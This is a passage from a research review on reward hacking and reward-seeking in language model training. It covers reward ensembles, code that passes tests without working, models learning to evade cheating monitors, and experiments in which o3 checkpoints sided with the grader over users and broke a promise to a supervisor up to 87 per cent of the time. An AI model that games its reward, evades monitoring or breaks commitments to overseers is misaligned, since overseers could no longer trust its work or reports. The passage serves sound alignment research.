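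The KL penalty and fresh data have at least partly persisted. None of the published recipes discussed so far describes training a language model to act on uncertainty about its reward, so this idea counts as dropped.

### Reward ensembles

Researchers have partly revived the idea by training several reward models and combining their scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain when this works. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance

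σ²·( 1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J )

Averaging the scores of five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60 per cent, and adding more models can't bring it below 50 per cent. Reward models trained on the same preference data often share errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, particularly when the models already differed before reward training. Some failures remained because every model in the ensemble shared them.

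Agreement among the reward models can't reveal an error they all share. If all five overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as an exact test of the answer. Disagreement among the models may not be a good guide to error either. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to a reward model's actual error.

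Searching harder increases the harm done by the remaining errors. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how much worse the selected answer can be, on average, than the best one available. The limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it doubles between 10 candidates and 10,000. Ensembles give useful protection against mistakes peculiar to one model, but little against a bias that all the labellers shared.

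### Rewards that a program checks

Replacing the reward model with a program removes the learned score, but a program can still test only part of what the developer wants. For example, a model can write code that passes its tests but doesn't do its job. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite developers' reports that recent frontier models still hack their rewards. Deducting reward when a monitor detects cheating makes the monitor part of what the model is trained to satisfy, so the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This also prevented some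 cheating that the monitor had missed, though they have tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

### Reward-seeking

A model may also learn to work out what will score well and act on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. The boat-racing program hacked its reward without any concept of reward. But a model that decides against cheating on a test because the grader would notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

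Behaviour alone can't identify a reward-seeking model when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts whichever style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. They used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

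They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party. They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others. The models' choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

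Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
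| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it was trained on any documents, so training it on documents in which the grader valued finishing changed little. Training it on documents in which the grader valued honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. Both sets of documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader wanted.

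These were unfinished versions with implanted beliefs, so the figures don't show how often the released o3 breaks promises. The size of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues compared two open-weight models with versions of the same models trained to hack rewards. For one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The blogger vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, which has public versions from before and after training on checkable rewards, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that such training need not make a model reward-seeking.

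### Why varied training may favour it

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Task variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of reinforcement learning, hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

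Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all use a single environment, a trick that works only there could earn reward in all 10,000. If they are split evenly across 100 environments, the trick could earn reward in only 100 attempts. Working out what the grader rewards could earn reward in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model, enough variety in environments can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at first.

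But trying to do what the developer intended also works across environments. When the grader is right, this earns the same reward as reward-seeking, so training favours neither. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where a grader rewards something the developer didn't want. Adding more environments may therefore remove narrow tricks without removing reward-seeking, and environments with faulty graders could strengthen it. Developers are unlikely to give up variety, given the gains that DeepSeek attributes to it, so correcting faulty graders is a more realistic way to reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking.
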